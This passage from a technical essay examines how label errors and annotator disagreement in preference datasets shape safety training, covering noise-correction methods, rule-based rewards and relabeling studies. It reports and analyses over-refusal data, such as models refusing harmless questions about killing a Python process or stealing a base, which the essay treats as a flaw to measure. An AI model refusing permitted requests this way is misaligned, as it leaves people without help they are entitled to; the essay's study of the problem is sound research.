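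Unlike a single labeled item, a pair can have its answers swapped and its label reversed without changing the judgment it describes. The proof relies on this property, so the equivalence requires a score that changes sign but not magnitude when the answers are swapped. Any difference between two rewards meets this condition, but a judge model that reads both answers together and favors the left one doesn't.

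The flips are random on every pair only if an answer's position is also unrelated to its content. Suppose annotators truly prefer answer A 20% of the time. If A appears on each side equally often, its share of the recorded labels is 32%, just as with 20% random flips. If A comes from a model whose answers the developer always puts on the left, its share is 52%, so most labels favor the worse answer. The average error rate across the dataset may be unchanged, but the errors now depend on which model wrote the answer. Shuffling the answers prevents this only if it is done before annotators see them.

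### Why the error rate is hard to find

Even a single error rate is hard to estimate from the labels alone. If 79% of recorded labels favor an answer, annotators may prefer it 79% of the time and never make mistakes, or they may prefer it 98% of the time and have 20% of their labels flipped.

Patrini and colleagues estimate the flip rate by assuming that the data contain perfect examples, inputs whose true label is certain. They train a model on the noisy labels and find the inputs that it classifies most confidently. Any remaining uncertainty on those inputs must come from label errors. In the preference setting, if the model's most confident prediction is 80%, the estimated flip rate is 20%.

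The method fails if the model is overconfident. Judging by the singer pair, estimating the flip rate of HH-RLHF from the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained would give at most 0.01%. The method also does worse when data is scarce. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and with 60% of the labels wrong, forward correction reached 68% accuracy using the true matrix but 16% using the estimated one, compared with 17% for no correction.

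In principle, a developer can estimate the flip rate from comparisons among three answers, because flips make the three margins inconsistent and correcting with the right ε makes them agree. In the earlier example with 20% flips, by a rough calculation, detecting the inconsistency on one prompt takes more than 2,000 labels for each of the three comparisons, so the developer would have to pool many prompts. The method also assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, since any departure from the model would look like flips.

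Held-out labels with the same errors don't settle the matter either. Accuracy on them depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so it is a poor measure of the size of the margins. The ordinary DPO loss on them favors a model trained without the correction, because that model best predicts the recorded labels.

### Rare examples

Loss correction works on average over many labels, so it is unreliable when an example has only one or two. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) studies models that can memorize their training data, and how the benefit of correction depends on how often an example, or one very like it, appears. Correction pushes the model's prediction away from 50% and toward the example's more common label, which helps if most of its labels are right and hurts if most are wrong.

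For example, suppose the true label is "refuse", the error rate is 20%, and the example appears three times. Correction raises the predicted probability of the right label from 67% to 78% if two of the three labels are right, but lowers it from 33% to 22% if only one is. Most of the labels are wrong in 10% of cases with three appearances, and in fewer than one in 2,000 cases with 25. Liu's theorem guarantees that, at this error rate, correction has at least a 95% chance of helping once an example appears 17 times.

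Smoothing pulls predictions toward 50%, which is the opposite of what correction does. Liu proves that smoothing leads to fewer errors than correction on examples where most labels are wrong, and to more errors where most are right. If an example's only label is wrong, a model trained with the corrected loss memorizes that label completely, while one trained with 80/20 smoothing still gives the right answer a 20% probability.

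This doesn't make smoothing better on average. If the model's answers follow these probabilities, it errs on 32% of single-label examples with smoothing and on 20% with correction. But smoothing limits the damage from a wrong label. It caps the margin at 1.39 in either direction, so a reference model that strongly favors the right answer can still outweigh the label. Correction has no such cap. Most preference pairs have only one label, so the deciding factor is how many similar pairs the dataset contains. A developer may reasonably prefer smoothing for a rare kind of dangerous request, even though correction would be better for common, low-stakes requests such as recipes.

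### A separate error rate for each example

Newer methods replace the single rate ε with one that depends on the example. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). A small model estimates each pair's flip rate from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their reward margin. FA-DPO then applies forward correction at that rate. If the estimated rate is above one half, training pushes the language model toward the reversed label, which is like relabeling the pair. Training alternates between the language model and the flip model, and requires no clean training labels.

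To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues reversed labels on the pairs to which a simulated error model gave the highest probability of error. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO picked the better answer in 79% of clean test pairs, compared with 65% for DPO and 64% for robust DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 68.5%, against about 56% for the other two. With a smaller model, robust DPO's accuracy fell to 48%, below DPO's 52%, so when errors are concentrated on certain pairs, correcting for a uniform error rate can be worse than not correcting.

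The simulation favors FA-DPO, because the simulated errors and the flip model both follow a logistic formula based on similar features. With no added errors, the smaller model's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73% with FA-DPO and 68% with DPO, but its win rate was no better with FA-DPO (66.9% against 67.0%).

Without clean labels, FA-DPO also can't reliably identify which labels are wrong. If annotators prefer refusing 90% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, 82% of the recorded labels favor refusing. The same is true if they prefer refusing only 10% of the time and 90% of labels are flipped. FA-DPO has to rely on what the language model learned early in training and on the assumption that errors depend on length and the other features. If nearly all annotators wrongly prefer a refusal when a prompt sounds violent, the model learns that preference early in training too, and nothing in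 the data marks it as an error.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, accept that error rates for individual examples generally can't be found from noisy labels alone, and add a small set of clean ones. Their method is for ratings of single answers, such as likes, where swapping two answers can't merge the error rates. It therefore estimates two rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. It uses them to recover an estimate of the true rating:

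estimated true rating = (recorded rating − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

where a good rating is 1 and a bad one is 0. With μ at 0.1 and ν at 0.3, a good rating becomes 1.17 and a bad one −0.5.

CleanRM estimates the rates by comparing the recovered ratings with the clean ones using optimal transport, which finds the way to match two collections of points with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching a noisy example with a clean one is larger if their texts differ or their ratings disagree. Training adjusts μ and ν to lower the total penalty, so that similar texts get similar ratings. The reward model then learns with backward correction at the estimated rates. Pan and colleagues report that CleanRM outperformed other ways of handling noisy ratings and led to better language models.

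CleanRM is closer to cleaning than to retuning because the clean ratings provide information about the errors that no choice of β, λ or smoothing rate could. But those ratings have to cover the cases where annotators go wrong. If none of them concerns a harmless prompt that sounds violent, the question about killing a frozen program may be matched with clean examples about real violence, where a refusal deserves its good rating. CleanRM would then treat the annotators' bias toward refusing as correct.

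## Errors that depend on what the answer says

Random label flips weaken a learned preference without reversing it, but errors that depend on content can reverse it for some kinds of request while leaving the rest of the data intact. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. If annotators react to the word "kill", most of them may mark a refusal as the better answer.

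### When most labels on a topic are wrong

Xu and colleagues use the formula for random flips but give each pair its own flip rate ρ. An answer that people prefer with probability P then wins this share of the recorded labels:

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × P

When ρ is above one half, 1 − 2ρ is negative, so as more people prefer an answer, the share of recorded labels favoring it falls. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive DPO's best margin from this share, and the margin changes sign once the share drops below one half.

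Suppose harmless requests that sound dangerous make up 5% of a dataset. Each pair contrasts a helpful answer with a refusal, and people would prefer the helpful answer 90% of the time. Annotators reverse 70% of these labels and make no other mistakes. The helpful answer then wins only 34% of these comparisons (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), so the model learns to refuse these requests, even though only 3.5% of all labels in the dataset are wrong. Flipping 30% of all labels at random would produce more than eight times as many errors, but the helpful answer would still win 66% of these comparisons.

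The difference grows with more labels. With 25 labels on one such pair, the majority favors the helpful answer about 95% of the time under the random flips and about 5% of the time under the content-dependent errors. With 101 labels, the figures are 99.97% and 0.03%.

### Why one setting can't fix it

Lowering β partly makes up for random flips, but it strengthens a reversed preference. The table assumes a reference model that helps with the Python question half the time.

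| β | Helps, correct labels | Helps, 30% random flips | Helps, 70% of these labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 79% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

Raising β brings the model back toward the reference model, which helps half the time at best. It also discards what the model learned from the 95% of pairs with correct labels.

Correcting the loss for the average error rate doesn't help either. Correction moves predictions away from 50%, so correcting for a 3.5% error rate lowers the helpful answer's probability from 34% to 33%. Qu and colleagues derive an exact correction that uses a pair of weights for each example. On the Python question, a label for the helpful answer would need 17.5 times the weight of a label for the refusal, while on requests with correct labels the two weights would need to be equal. If the developer applied the 17.5 ratio to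 every request, the model would learn a 66% preference for answering a harmful request on which 90% of labels correctly favor refusing.

Adjusting λ, the weight on safety, can't correct the errors that arise when annotators judge by tone. Suppose the safety labels are meant to record which answer handles a request more appropriately, but annotators reverse 70% of them on the Python question, because it sounds violent, and 40% on a politely worded request for a singer's home address. A separate helpfulness reward favors answering by 1 point on both requests.

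| Request | Labels for refusing, without errors | Labels for refusing, with errors | Model favors refusing if λ is above (without errors) | Model favors refusing if λ is above (with errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's address | 90% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Python process | 10% | 66% | never | 0.60 |

With correct labels, any λ above 0.31 makes the model favor refusing the address request and answering the Python question. With the errors, λ has to be above 0.76 for the address and below 0.60 for the Python question, so no value works for both. The errors reverse the order of two requests that correct labels keep far apart, whereas in the earlier example of a singer's address and home town, random flips reversed two thresholds that were already nearly equal.

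### Over-caution and confusion

Biased annotators may mostly make a model too cautious, and a developer can correct this by retuning if the bias is uniform. Suppose annotators rate every refusal 1 point too high. Every learned margin for refusing then rises by 1 point, from −2.2 to −1.2 on the Python question and from 2.2 to 3.2 on a request that deserves a refusal. The gap between the two margins stays the same, so a 1-point penalty on refusals undoes the bias exactly. A lower λ does nearly the same if answering is about equally helpful on every request. In signal detection terms, the bias lowers the criterion without changing d′, which measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

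Confusing alarming words with harm is different because it changes which requests look more dangerous than others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove conditions under which label errors preserve this order. One sufficient condition is that the error rate on any given example is the same whichever class is correct, and that errors become rarer as the answer becomes clearer. Temperature noise meets this condition. Annotators who react to the word "kill" don't, since they make most of their mistakes on unambiguous questions.

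Label errors can cause harm even when they never outnumber the correct labels. Menon and colleagues show that if flip rates vary with content but stay below one half, the best yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 50% stays the same. For any other threshold t, the matching threshold on the recorded labels is t + ρ × (1 − 2t), where ρ is the flip rate. For example, a developer might want the model to refuse once a request has a 20% chance of being harmful, because a dangerous answer does more damage than a needless refusal. The matching threshold on the recorded labels is then 26% for a topic with 10% flips and 44% for a topic with 40% flips. Using a single threshold for both would make the model too permissive on the first topic or too cautious on the second.

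Annotators can also err more in one direction than in the other. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the exact condition under which such errors leave the best classifier unchanged. Suppose annotators recognize every harmful request but also call 30% of harmless ones harmful. The condition then fails for requests with a 29 to 50% chance of being harmful, which the best classifier for these labels would wrongly treat as harmful. If the 30% applies to all topics, the model can correct every decision by refusing only when the predicted chance of a "harmful" label exceeds 65% instead of 50%. If it applies only to requests that sound violent, the same change makes the model answer calmly worded requests that have up to a 65% chance of being harmful.

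The labels alone don't reveal which kind of bias a dataset has. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that without known error rates, noisy labels can't identify the best classifier, except in two-class problems where both classes are equally common. Harmful and harmless requests don't usually meet that condition, because harmful ones are usually much rarer. Methods that estimate errors pair by pair need extra assumptions, and they can flag many correct labels. In tests of content-dependent flips in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), two detectors found nearly every flip, but at least 63% of the pairs they flagged had correct labels.

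### A simulation of reversed preferences

The reversal is clear when Xu and colleagues apply their simulated, content-dependent errors to HH_Golden, a dataset in which the chosen and rejected answers differ sharply. The table gives the share of clean test pairs for which a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model picked the better answer after training.

| Labels reversed | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
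| 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

DPO's accuracy is close to the share of labels that remained correct, as expected if the model learned the wrong preference on almost every kind of pair with reversed labels and the right one on the rest. If 40% of labels were instead flipped at random, most labels on every clear-cut pair would still favor the right answer, given enough data. Rescaling the margins with β wouldn't improve accuracy, which depends only on the sign of each margin.

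Robust DPO, which corrects for a single error rate, gained about 3 points with 10% of labels reversed but lost its advantage by 40%. It helped the model's own answers more: with 10% reversed, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%, while robust DPO's was 83%. Correcting for an average error rate can therefore limit the damage when few labels are reversed. FA-DPO, which estimates an error rate for each pair, did well throughout, although the simulated errors suited its assumptions.

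### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Real annotators can have biases like these. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US. The paper also compares human safety labels with a reward based on written rules.

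The comparison covers three language models, each about the size of GPT-4, that differ only in their training. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, and the second was also trained on human safety labels. To produce these labels, annotators collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The annotators knew OpenAI's policies and had labeled similar prompts for months. The safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

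For the third model, Mu and colleagues added a rule-based score to the helpfulness reward. A language model estimated the probability that an answer had each of several simple features, such as a refusal, an apology or a judgment of the user. The rules specified which features were desirable for each type of request, and the score was a weighted sum of the probabilities. Setting this up required 518 human-labeled answers.

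Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table also includes results from automated grading on a separate set of prompts. The d′ values are rough calculations from the automated results, counting any answer to a harmful request as a refusal if it contained no disallowed content.

| Safety training | Safe answers, human evaluation | Over-refusals, human evaluation | Safe answers, automated | Over-refusals, automated | d′, automated |
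|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 1.9% | 87.0% | 2.2% | 3.1 |
| Human labels | 100% | 15.3% | 99.0% | 15.6% | 3.4 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 3.0% | 94.0% | 5.1% | 3.2 |

Human labels made the model safer, but over-refusals rose by more than 13 percentage points. The model refused to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, apparently because of the word "stealing". However, the totals fit a uniform shift toward caution at least as well as they fit confusion over particular words. The three models' d′ values, which measure how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, differ by no more than chance could explain. The models may therefore be equally good at making this distinction and differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

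Results on XSTest also suggest that alarming words were only part of the problem. The model trained on human labels refused 4.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are full of such words. Most of the model's over-refusals in the human evaluation therefore probably came from the other harmless prompts, which a moderation model had flagged as unsafe in real conversations.

Wrong labels may not have caused the over-refusals. In the first training run with human labels, the model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the choice of answers that annotators had compared. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a low-rated refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Even if every rating was correct, it would have learned that refusing is usually good. Mu and colleagues then replaced one of the weaker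 answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal and retrained. The results in the table come from this repaired version.

The two kinds of safety training also used labels that differed on what to refuse. Among the prompts that the automatic labels for the rules marked as harmless, 85% had the same human label. Some of the apparent over-caution may therefore reflect a different reading of the policy. Mu and colleagues also varied the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the rule-based training and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They didn't plot this trade-off for training on the human labels, so a better ratio might have removed many of the over-refusals without changing the labels.

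Adding rules to reward models that were already trained on safety data gives somewhat better evidence that the frontier can move. With the reward model trained on human labels, the rules cut over-refusals by 16%. Another reward model, trained on safety data labeled under an older policy, also produced a model that refused too much. Adding the rules to that reward model cut over-refusals by 10% and improved safety. A change in caution alone wouldn't explain an improvement in both, but without a curve for the older data, the gain could still have come from poor settings. The rules also supplied information about the current policy that the old labels didn't contain, which a change in β could not have done.

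### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has since changed what its safety training rewards. It trained o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before answering. Training still rewarded the model for correctly choosing whether to refuse, and that choice could depend on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

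GPT-5's training instead used safe completions, a method that bases the reward on the answer rather than the request. Two reward models score the answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose an answer that gives the singer's address scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. A refusal that suggests writing to the singer's agency might be just as safe but score 0.5 for helpfulness, and so get 0.5. The model can therefore get a higher reward by making its refusals more helpful, which training on the refusal decision alone doesn't encourage.

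Yuan and colleagues tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. In automated grading, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about illicit behavior.

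The frontier seems to have moved outward, but mostly because the model gave better answers, not because it got better at recognizing harmful requests. By automated grading, helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless prompts. It rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts, where the model replaced bare refusals with explanations and safe alternatives. Correcting labels that only compare refusing with complying couldn't have produced this gain, because the developer would have wanted neither answer.

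### Relabeling with adaptive rules

Written rules can also replace the labels themselves. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) relabeled part of HH-RLHF using a set of 100 safety rules written by GPT-4. For each pair, a small model picked the five rules on which the two answers were likely to differ most, favoring rules relevant to the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then rated both answers by those rules, and the answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one.

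Li and colleagues prove that picking the rules on which two answers differ most gives the most information about the true preference. They assume that the more strongly a rule separates two answers, the more likely it is to favor the right one. A rule such as "condemn violence" could break this assumption on the Python question, because a stern refusal would follow the rule much better than a useful answer would.

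They then trained reward models on the same pairs with either the original or the new labels and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench. These are the results for 5,000 pairs, averaged over two random selections of data.

| Test | Pairs | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a model shouldn't answer | 136 | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
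| Offensive requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| All safety tests | 740 | 91.2% | 93.7% |

Training on the new labels raised the reward model's overall score by 2.5 points but made it worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous. It preferred a refusal on about 26 of the 250 such requests in XSTest, up from 15 with the original labels. It did no better on the XSTest prompts that should be refused, so the original labels were better on XSTest. The gap on harmless prompts was just as large with 1,000 or 2,000 pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

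Refusing is right in 490 of the 740 pairs, so the overall score is weighted toward caution. Accuracy on those 490 rose from 89.8% to 95.8%. If both kinds of request counted equally, the overall gain would shrink from 2.5 points to 0.8. If preferring the refusal counts as refusing, sensitivity (d′) rises only from 2.8 to 3.0, while the criterion falls from 0.14 to −0.23. Most of the change is therefore a stronger tendency to prefer refusals.

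Longer training had a similar effect without relabeling. On 1,000 synthetic pairs, going from one pass over the data to four lowered the score on harmless XSTest prompts from 94.0% to 90.0% and raised the score on questions a model shouldn't answer from 88.2% to 91.2%. A developer who wanted only the extra caution could perhaps have gotten much of it by changing the training settings.

The choice of rules may explain the loss on harmless prompts. Many of the 100 rules reward avoiding or discouraging things like cybercrime, dangerous stunts or illegal drug use. A few reward usefulness in general, but none penalizes refusing a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Relabeling by these rules can remove some of the annotators' mistakes but add new errors that depend on what the answer says.

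## When a label is not wrong but answers a different question

Measuring an error rate requires a correct label for every pair, but many pairs have none until somebody decides how to judge them. Suppose one annotator prefers the response that refuses to give out the singer's address, and another prefers the response that gives it. One of them may have clicked the wrong button, or they may disagree about how much privacy famous people can expect. Or one may have picked the safer response and the other the more helpful one, in which case both labels can be right. Only the wrong click needs correcting, but a tool that looks for surprising labels could flag any of these.

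### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot replies in 350 conversations. They trained a small model to predict each person's ratings from simple features, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. They then compared each model's rules with those of a model trained on safety experts' ratings.

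Some people rated a reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded well. The task was to judge only the reply, so these ratings are mistakes. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough. Age groups also differed. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and later asked about Mount Everest. Millennials rated this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

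Better instructions would prevent the mistakes, and a clearer policy would settle whether a chatbot may change the subject, but neither would make the age groups share the same values. But the small models only approximate how people decide, matching 71 to 91% of labels in validation tests.

Annotators may also have no opinion to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real view on, and often gave a different answer months later. Asking an annotator the same question twice can reveal such labels, but not differences in how annotators interpret the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

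### The safer of two harmful answers

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) filtered 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF to find those with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o mini classified each answer as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It judged 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. In HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) passed the filter, and these make up a new dataset called PiKacHHU.

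Most of the discarded labels are not mistakes, though these figures look like very high error rates. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators marked the safer of two answers, which can still be harmful. Kumar and colleagues explain that in HH-RLHF the rejected answer is often just the less helpful one. We can use their counts to calculate how often the judge contradicted the order of a pair.

| Judge's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
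|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains labels that put an unsafe answer above a safe one. By this calculation, they make up about 1 pair in 300, although Kumar and colleagues call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted". The low figure is also consistent with the 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF labels that Cleanlab flagged.

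The discarded pairs can still be useful for training. DPO uses only the difference between two answers, so a pair of harmful answers trains the model to prefer the milder one, but gives it no example of a safe answer. A pair of safe answers can teach helpfulness, but it can also work against safety. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a US senator's home address, and the chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" rather than a polite refusal. The chosen answer doesn't reveal anything, but training on many such pairs would make refusals less likely.

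Filtering therefore replaced the questions "which is safer?" and "which is better?" with "which is safe?" That may suit a developer who wants to train only for safety. The counts don't show that filtering produces a better model, because Kumar and colleagues didn't train on the unfiltered pairs for comparison.

The counts also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o mini, which then scored the trained models, so any bias it has could affect both the cleaning and the evaluation. When two of the researchers labeled 200 model answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with them on 93%, but they labeled as unsafe 13 of the 100 answers it had passed as safe. Claude Sonnet 5, using the same policy, agreed with the researchers on only 82%, so a different judge would probably have kept a different set of pairs.

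### One verdict for several values

A single label can also combine answers to several questions. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that GPT-4 scored the answers on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Safety was not one of the criteria. The version commonly used for DPO labels the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

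*Helpful or Safe?* (ICML 2026) tests whether these labels measure general quality or reflect a particular balance of values. The study rescored 500 random pairs with reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose model trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with the labels on 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM, another general-purpose model, agreed on 74.6%. ArmoRM's separate safety score, trained on other data, agreed on only 45.2%, which is below chance (p = 0.033). The study concludes that the labels are consistent with one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not with a universal standard of quality.

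The evidence that the labels favor less safe answers is weak. With 500 pairs, the 45.2% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true figure could be just below 50%. A figure that close to 50% would be unsurprising if most prompts were like a request for a pancake recipe, where neither answer is dangerous. The average over random pairs also doesn't show which answers the labels favor in the few cases where safety is at stake. But the choice of scorer clearly matters. A developer who cleaned these 500 labels by flagging every disagreement with a reward model would flag 27% using Skywork and 55% using the safety score.

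Merging the questions also keeps the developer from choosing how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness. Suppose 90% of annotators favor refusing the singer request when asked which answer is safer, and 20% do when asked which is more helpful. If half the labels answer each question, 55% of them favor refusing. A developer who knows which labels answer which question can raise λ, the weight on safety, to 0.8, which brings the share to 76%. Otherwise, the even split of labels in effect fixes λ at 0.5. The developer can regain the choice by sorting the labels by question, but not by deleting the ones that seem inconsistent.

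Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, treat such conflicts as noise when training image generators. One picture may be more attractive while the other matches the prompt better, so a single label gives conflicting training signals. They train first on pairs where the criteria agree, then use the resulting model to relabel the rest, and report a better match with human preferences. The same approach would be riskier for safety, because models learn how to trade off safety against helpfulness from pairs in which the safer answer is less helpful. A model trained only on pairs without that conflict has little basis for labeling the pairs that have it.

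### New labels for difficult prompts

Asking people the same question again doesn't necessarily settle which label is right. WildGuardMix is a dataset for training safety classifiers, which are models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) used three small classifiers to find the dataset's most difficult prompts, those whose average predicted probability of being harmful was between 35 and 65%. Six university students then labeled these prompts without seeing the original labels. They rated harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "safe" or "harmful", and wrote one sentence describing what the user wanted. The final dataset has 1,275 prompts.

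The new labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of prompts. Of all prompts, 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% went from harmful to safe, so the students were only slightly more cautious overall. The disagreements were concentrated among adversarial prompts, which often hide a harmful request inside a story or role-play.

The students often disagreed with each other too, so the 27.5% is not an error rate. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labeled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If safe and harmful prompts were about equally common, replacing one student's labels with another's would have changed about 22% of them, not much less than the 27.5% changed by replacing the original labels. The prompts were also unusually hard, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower.

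Ferrao and colleagues also tested the new labels by training the same classifier on the same prompts with either the original or the new labels. The new labels raised the mean F1 on held-out tests from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822. F1 combines how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The gain from the new labels alone could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the study's best classifier extended about 0.012 on either side of its score. F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or just moved its threshold to a better place.

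### When cleaning changes the target

If cleaning replaces one reasonable standard with another, the model trained on the cleaned labels will score higher by the new standard and lower by the old one. Suppose the two standards disagree on 20 of 100 test prompts, and each model follows the standard used to label its training data 90% of the time.

| Training labels | Score by the original standard | Score by the new standard |
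|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 74 |
| Cleaned | 74 | 90 |

Neither model has learned its task better than the other. If the disputed prompts concern particular topics, changing β or λ won't turn one model into the other. A matched-curve test scored by the new standard could therefore support the limit hypothesis even though none of the original labels was a mistake. The same test could show that cleaning lowered the frontier if it were scored by the original standard. To avoid this, researchers have to define safety and helpfulness before anyone cleans the labels, and use the same definitions for both models.

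Even a filter that isn't defined in terms of values can change the training target. On two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who gave the most inconsistent answers. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the removed answers didn't reflect real preferences. Inconsistent annotators also tended to err in one direction, so collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't have averaged the errors out. But the filter also changed whose opinions counted, and the remaining annotators may have different values as well as more stable ones.

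### What a written policy settles

Developers can reply that choosing the target is their job. Once they have written down what the model should do, some labels are plainly wrong by that standard, however sincere the annotators were. If the policy forbids revealing private addresses, a label that favors giving out the singer's address is an error, even if half the public would have chosen it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly argues that when all the relevant principles favor one answer, an annotator who picks the other has misread or ignored the text.

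*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measured how often human preference labels contradict a set of principles. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, including being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In 15 to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers, so the principles alone couldn't determine the label. When at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, human labels still favored the other answer in 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

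Those percentages probably overstate the number of plain errors. The 21 principles come from a different project, so the annotators weren't trying to apply them. The HH-RLHF workers largely decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and they sometimes interpreted the term loosely. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, found that some of the prompts the workers wrote to provoke harmful answers were innocuous, including one about whether time flows only forward.

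GPT-4o's reading of the principles is also open to dispute. When Buyl and colleagues asked other models which answer was better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted 9.3% of the clear cases in HH-RLHF and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted 15.6%. GPT-4o contradicted fewer than 1%, as expected, because its own judgments determined which cases were clear.

The case for relabeling is strongest when there is a specific policy to follow. But if the original annotators never saw that policy, any improvement may come from telling the model what the developer wants, as with OpenAI's rule-based rewards, rather than from removing mistakes.

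### What filtering out disagreement loses

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters before DPO. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale, with about three raters per answer. Raters differed on 85.3% of the answers, though even a one-point difference counted. The researchers trained seven language models on each version of the toxicity ratings.

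| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

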